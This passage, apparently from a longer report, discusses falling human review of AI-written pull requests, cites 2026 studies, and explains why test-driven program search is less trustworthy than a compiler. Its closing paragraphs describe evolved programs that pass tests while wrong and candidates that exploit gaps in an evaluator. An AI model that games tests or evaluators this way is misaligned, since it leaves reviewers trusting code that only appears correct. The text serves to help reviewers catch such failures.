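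The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

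| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median size also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

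He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Human review coverage fell mainly because of the volume of pull requests.

The company didn't undo changes more often than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure provides little information about undetected faults. He and colleagues warn that it misses defects and maintenance problems. They also chose an unusually favourable case, a company with no limits on spending for AI tools, so other companies may have different results.

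Evidence from open-source projects on how closely people review AI-written code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Projects may well be skipping review for many changes and spending longer on the ones they do review.

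### Why a search is not a compiler

Loukides and Henney (2021), in *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code*, point out that programmers once cared about the low-level instructions a compiler produced, but now almost never look at them. They suggest that programmers might eventually treat code from a language model the same way, provided that people can specify a program's behaviour precisely enough to be highly confident that the generated code is correct. Until then, they expect readability to matter whenever people have to debug the code.

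A search that works from tests doesn't meet that condition. A compiler starts from a complete program. The line `x*x + x` determines the right answer for every x, and a correct compiler must produce code that gives it. A programmer who ignores the compiler's output can still read the source code to see what the program should do on every input. The three fitness cases in the small GP run didn't specify the answer for most inputs, so the 19-node program could have a perfect score and still be wrong.

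Compilers also have bugs, but they don't use the user's tests to select their output. An evolutionary search tries thousands of programs and keeps one that passes those tests, so any faults in the final program are ones the tests failed to detect. People also have more chances to notice bugs in a popular compiler, which has translated an enormous number of programs, than in an evolved program that may have only one user.

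A language model that writes code from a description is somewhere in between. The description can convey a purpose that tests leave out, but ordinary language doesn't have one exact translation into code. Loukides and Henney suggest that people may need a new language for describing programs, almost as detailed as today's programming languages. Someone would then have to read and check those descriptions, which might take much of the work that generated code was supposed to save.

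Ordinary tests can overlook the requirement that a program be fast. Permutation sort, for example, tries different orders of a list until it finds one that is sorted. A list of 5 different numbers has only 120 possible orders, so a test on it would pass almost instantly. A list of 20 has about 2.4 quintillion, which would take about 77 years to go through at a billion per second. A test that checks only the answer on short lists can't distinguish this method from a fast one.

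In some cases testing or proof can replace reading. The 6-multiplexer has only 64 possible inputs, and Langdon's system tested programs on all of them. Nobody needs to read a program that passed to confirm its answers, however many useless nodes it contains. A circle packing can also be accepted without reading the code, because anyone can check that the circles fit in the square and don't overlap. A proof can replace reading a sorting program if the specification is complete and the proof checker is sound. In all these cases, something must also prevent the program from causing harm while it runs, because checking its answers wouldn't detect that it had also deleted a file, for example.

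Testing can't replace reading for most of the software in the repair experiments. A web server, for example, can receive too many different requests to test them all. A program that detects cyberattacks can't be tested on every input either, because attackers can choose inputs that its designers never thought of. Someone still has to look for requirements that are missing from the tests or the specification.

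A reviewer with little time may do better to read the evaluator before the programs. The load balancer's simulator, for example, was much shorter than the average evolved program in the same experiments. The same evaluator also scores every candidate, so closing one gap in it can rule out many exploits. But reading it won't expose every gap. In the geophysics case, the specialist recognised the problem from the rock layers themselves.
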